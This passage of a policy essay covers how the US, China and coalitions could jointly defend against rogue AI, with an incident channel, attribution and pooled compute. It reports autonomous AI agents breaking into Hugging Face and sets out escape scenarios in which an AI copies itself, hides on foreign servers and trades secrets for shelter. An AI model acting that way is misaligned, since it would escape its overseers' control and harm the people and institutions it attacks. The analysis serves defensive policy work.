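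The initiative gives less reason to expect that other states would accept a coalition. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil stayed out, and Indonesia objected that boardings would infringe its sovereignty. Participants have also kept many interceptions secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the initiative works or whether it has stopped innocent ships. The comparison is also limited because missiles on a ship can't copy themselves while officials wait for an answer, as an AI system might. The precedent supports starting with a few willing states and asking permission for each new power. It offers little support for withholding protection from outsiders, since they never had to wait for help that members already had.

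### Which changes would help most?

Guaranteed patches would probably do more for outsiders than any change to the coalition's voting rules. A coalition could promise that every fix for shared software will reach the whole world on the same day, by a fixed deadline, and that members won't quietly protect themselves weeks earlier. It would need exceptions for critical systems that have to be patched first, such as the servers that deliver the fix. It should also pay people to install fixes in places that can't afford to hire them, and scan important software made outside the coalition, such as Finacle. Members would lose a short head start and spend some money, and the patches would help outsiders regardless of their opinion of the coalition.

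Every country should also have a contact who can receive a warning at any hour and act on it, and members should agree to use that contact before they do anything in the country's networks. Under the African Union's approach, a country that receives such a warning has a duty to respond. The coalition could also give members notice before it withdraws a tool, except in a real emergency. A corrupt official might tip off the attacker, which is a reason to choose the contacts carefully and limit what the first message reveals.

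Publishing the criteria is easier but gives outsiders less assurance. Anthropic already publishes much of what it looks for, but outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same test to a bank in Lagos as to one in London. They could check if Anthropic also published the number of applications and refusals by country, with the reasons for refusal, and this wouldn't expose anyone's security flaws.

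A right of appeal is the hardest change to make effective. A panel independent of the AI company and of any single government could review refusals, require reasons for them and correct mistakes. It could have helped Infosys, but it could not have overruled the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. The United States would have to limit its own power by law to promise foreign members that they would keep their access if its policy changed, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

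## Could rival powers share a defense against rogue AI?

No government controls a rogue AI, so none can count on being spared. The United States and China could therefore use their compute to defend against one together. The two countries alone host 82 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's data on where compute is located.

Adding China's chips would raise the limit on *k* only slightly, from 72 to 82 against an attacker with 1 percent of the world's compute. China's police and engineers would matter more, since only they can act inside China. Without their help, an AI driven off American servers could hide in China, which has the world's second-largest national stock of chips.

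In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The platform's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The episode suggests that the sides in a fight against rogue AI might not divide along national lines. It is no evidence that Beijing would cooperate, though, because anyone can download an open model without China's agreement.

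### Where the common interest stops

If Chinese intelligence used AI to break into American power companies, some of China's 10 percent of AI compute would be used in the attack. The same would be true of American compute if the National Security Agency did this to China. Neither government will help defend the other against its own spies, so a shared defense would have to be limited to kinds of attack that neither wants to use. That would clearly include terrorists trying to engineer a virus, but criminal hackers are a harder case because a government may tolerate a gang that robs only foreigners.

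Even a rogue AI might not unite the two governments. If it did most of its damage in one country, the other might be slow to help. An AI that wanted to survive could offer one government the other's secrets in return for shelter. A government whose company had lost control of an AI might prefer to hide this, because admitting it would reveal what the model could do and how badly the company had guarded it. The common interest would be clearest once the AI had spread through both countries and neither could hope to use it, but by then it would be much harder to contain. The two governments would do better to agree on their obligations to each other before they know whose AI has escaped.

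### Accident or attack?

If the 700 agents had broken into a Chinese state bank instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to OpenAI, an American company that consults the US government about its most sensitive discoveries. OpenAI would have truthfully told them that nobody ordered the attack, but it would presumably have said the same if someone had.

Investigators usually identify hackers by their habits, such as the hours they work, the languages they use, and the code and servers they reuse, but hackers can fake these. When Russian military hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, they planted clues in their code that pointed to North Korea. AI agents make identification harder because they can work at all hours, in any language, and write new tools for each target. Knowing which model was used may also reveal little about who started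 the attack, since anyone, anywhere, can use an openly available Chinese model.

Whoever was running the AI usually has the best evidence: the instructions it received, the log of what it did, and the record of who paid for the chips. But they also decide what to hand over. A company could reduce suspicion by regularly giving an outside body a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. This would prove that the company had not rewritten its logs after the incident, but not that it had logged everything.

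What a government does after an incident can be more convincing than what it says. In a hypothetical example, 100 serious AI attacks come from a rival's territory, of which 10 are by escaped AIs and 90 are secret operations. The rival reports all 10 escapes but also claims that 45 of its operations were escapes. Only 10 of its 55 claims are true, so each has an 18 percent chance of being true. When asked, the rival promptly shuts down 9 of the 10 escaped AIs but only 6 of its 90 operations. An attack that ends in a prompt shutdown therefore has a 60 percent chance of having been an escape. The shutdown is better evidence because an attacker loses something by ending an operation and almost nothing by making a false claim, though it could end an operation that had already achieved its purpose.

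Governments that expect rivals to sabotage their AI projects, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, may also mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again under Trump, at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead," according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The two countries didn't formalize anything at the time.

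On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. He made the proposal even though, twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. The talks left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), although looser controls were among Xi's main requests that week. On September 24, the day of his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

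The White House nevertheless published an agreement late on September 25, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news article reposted by ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They announced it alongside faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also wrote that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," although the Chinese version calls it AI.

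On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The new limits also cover Chinese companies renting computing power in data centers outside China, a practice the rules had mostly allowed. If the department enforces them, China will have less compute than the earlier estimates suggest, and American cloud companies will see less of what Chinese developers are doing.

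Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) was no more specific. At the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

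The next day, Bessent announced a result that sounded more definite. In an interview, he said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

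The US and Chinese governments have published little more on rogue AI than a sentence about a communication channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the channel would work

Very little is known about how the incident channel between the US and China would work. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It is unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). As far as the public record shows, neither government has named the office that would answer or reported using the channel.

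Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could set up such a mechanism without first trusting each other, as long as they recognize that they share some vulnerabilities. He suggests they name contacts, agree on how to classify incidents, and write emergency procedures, so that each side could find out early what had happened and what the other intended. None of these steps would require either side to reveal how its models work.

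Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record, though. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A government that is angry, or has not yet decided what to say, may not answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, state their remedy in the title of their commentary on the September summit: *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

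The channel also leaves out the companies. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, considers this a key gap. In the months before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, a hotline between governments would have helped only if the company had told Washington first.

The Trump administration has limited how far such cooperation can go. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." That position allows a channel for warnings but probably rules out an inspectorate.

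### Earlier defenses across political lines

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers, and China was among the countries with the most infections. Each infected machine generated a daily list of web addresses and checked them for new instructions, so the worm's makers needed to register only one address to control the machines. Defenders worked out how the worm made its lists and tried to register or block every address first. An early version generated 250 addresses a day, some ending in .cn, China's national domain.

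In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition against the Conficker worm. The coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group, included security companies, researchers, the body that coordinates internet addresses, and China's domain registry. When a later version of the worm raised the number of addresses its makers could use to 50,000 a day, spread over more than 100 national domains, the group persuaded registries around the world to help block them. The group largely kept the makers from using the addresses, but they still got an update through by passing it from one infected machine to another, and the group never cleaned up most of the infected computers.

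Several things made it easy for China to take part. The worm was not known to belong to any government, it was hurting China as much as anyone, and the Chinese registry only had to block addresses it already controlled. The lists of addresses that members had to share were useless for attacking anyone else. The group gradually became less active as the worm went quiet, and no political quarrel broke it up.

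Cooperation in FIRST, an international forum of teams that respond to computer break-ins, turned out to be more fragile. In September 2019, FIRST suspended Huawei, citing the export rules of the United States, where the forum is registered. The United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist that May. In March 2022, FIRST suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine the month before. Neither decision depended on a finding that the suspended teams had misused information from other members, and computers in all these countries still needed protection from the same criminals.

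Microsoft had a more direct reason to limit what it shared. Since 2008 it has given security companies early notice of flaws in its software, so that their products can block attacks as soon as a fix comes out. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups and investigated whether they had learned of the flaw from one of its early notices. It then stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. China has required this within 48 hours since 2021. Those companies now get a general description when the fix is released.

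Microsoft has not publicly proved that there was a leak. Its new rule is at least based on what a country's law requires, so China could get its companies readmitted by changing the law. But the episode shows how quickly sharing can end when the shared information is a means of attack. Conficker's lists of addresses were not a means of attack, and a warning that a particular AI is loose, along with the accounts and servers it is using, would not be one either.

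### Keeping chips and models from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* has a plan for cooperation between rivals as well as one for mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors, by which they mean "terrorist groups and small pariah states." They take their model from the controls on nuclear material and on the ingredients of chemical weapons, and propose three kinds of measures:

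- **Chips.** Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use features in the chips themselves that report where they are.
- **Weights.** Developers would guard those of their most advanced models, including from their own employees.
- **Use.** AI companies would detect and block malicious requests, as companies that make DNA to order can screen for known germs.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent for the general idea of rivals cooperating against a shared threat. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it while aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. Despite their rivalry, both were better off with fewer nuclear states.

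A system for finding terrorists' chips would also find China's. Washington considers several hundred thousand chips in China to be contraband, and a chip that reported its location would help American officials trace them. Beijing has already objected to the idea. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the risk that chips sold in China could be tracked or switched off from abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues list reporting suspicious shipments "to allies" among the tasks ahead, and they want the Western world to stay at the forefront of AI. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should help run such a system.

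Each rival could track the chips on its own territory and report only thefts and suspicious exports bound for third countries. That would protect both sides' secrets but also let either side overlook its own smugglers.

Open models are a further difficulty, because Chinese developers have published the weights of very capable ones and nobody can now take them back. Hugging Face was glad in July that such models were available. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology," and many developing countries would probably agree. The controls also do less against a rogue AI than against terrorists, because a rogue AI could rent or hack into chips that a data center's owner had bought legally. On balance, the most promising part of the plan is the rule against releasing or losing control of the few models that could help somebody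 make a biological weapon, because neither Washington nor Beijing has any reason to want those models in circulation.

### A common pool of compute

A more ambitious design would put the rivals' compute under an international body that all of them monitor. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) as the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside the question of whether governments would agree.

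If it worked, such a body would satisfy Barak's first condition almost by definition. One set of managers would control most of the compute able to run powerful AI, and every member could check what they were doing. Suspicion would also fall, since a secret military project would have to take place outside the pool.

A government can seize any chips in its territory. If the United States and China pooled their compute without moving it, 88 percent of the pool would be on American soil, and the US government could quickly take it back. Monitors would let China detect a seizure but not prevent it. To split the pool evenly, the United States would have to send China 31 percent of the world's compute, about three times what China has now, and no American president would do that. Chips that ran only with both governments' permission might remove the temptation to seize them, but then either government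 could block the defense in an emergency.

No existing organization is an obvious host for the pool either. In July 2026, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and the American-led groups leave out China.

A much smaller pool would avoid the worst of this. If the United States and China each contributed 1 percent of their compute, the pool would hold 0.82 percent of the world's total, 82 times as much as a criminal group with 0.01 percent. Neither country would lose much if the other seized its contribution. They could use the pool to track escaped AIs or test methods for detecting them. They should probably not use it to search for software flaws, because each government would be tempted to exploit the flaws before anyone had fixed them.

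### The least that rivals could do

Amodei asked the Security Council in September 2026 to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Systems for verifying the commitments would come next, and a global alert system after that. The United States and China have started with the alerts. That order makes sense for two governments that don't trust each other, since a warning can be useful even when nobody can verify a promise. Three commitments would cover the basics:

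1. *Notify.* A government that learns of an AI acting outside its owner's control, and likely to reach the other country, says so within a few hours. It gives the accounts, servers and methods the AI is using but not the model's design.
2. *Preserve the evidence.* The company keeps its logs and a copy of the AI, unconnected to any network, so that investigators can later establish who gave it which instructions.
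3. *Shut it down at home.* Each government stops the AI on its own territory, under its own law. Nobody has to enter a foreign network, and so nobody has to settle whether that would be legal.

Each government could do all this with its own police and companies, much as the Chinese registry blocked addresses in its own domain. Presidents Obama and Xi made such promises in September 2015. They agreed that their countries would respond promptly to requests about malicious hacking, collect electronic evidence, act against attacks coming from their own territory, and set up a hotline. By late 2018, regular talks on cybercrime had stopped, and American officials were accusing China of breaking another part of the deal, a pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking.

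The 2015 agreement was mostly about human hackers, some of whom worked for the governments that had promised to stop them. An escaped AI would be working for neither government, so both should find it easier to keep their word. The agreement is most likely to fail when an escape has to be reported, because the government that reports it embarrasses itself and one of its most valuable companies. A government is more likely to make that report if the two sides are already in routine contact. After Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, operators at both ends sent each other test messages every hour to make sure that the equipment worked and that someone was there to receive a message at any time.
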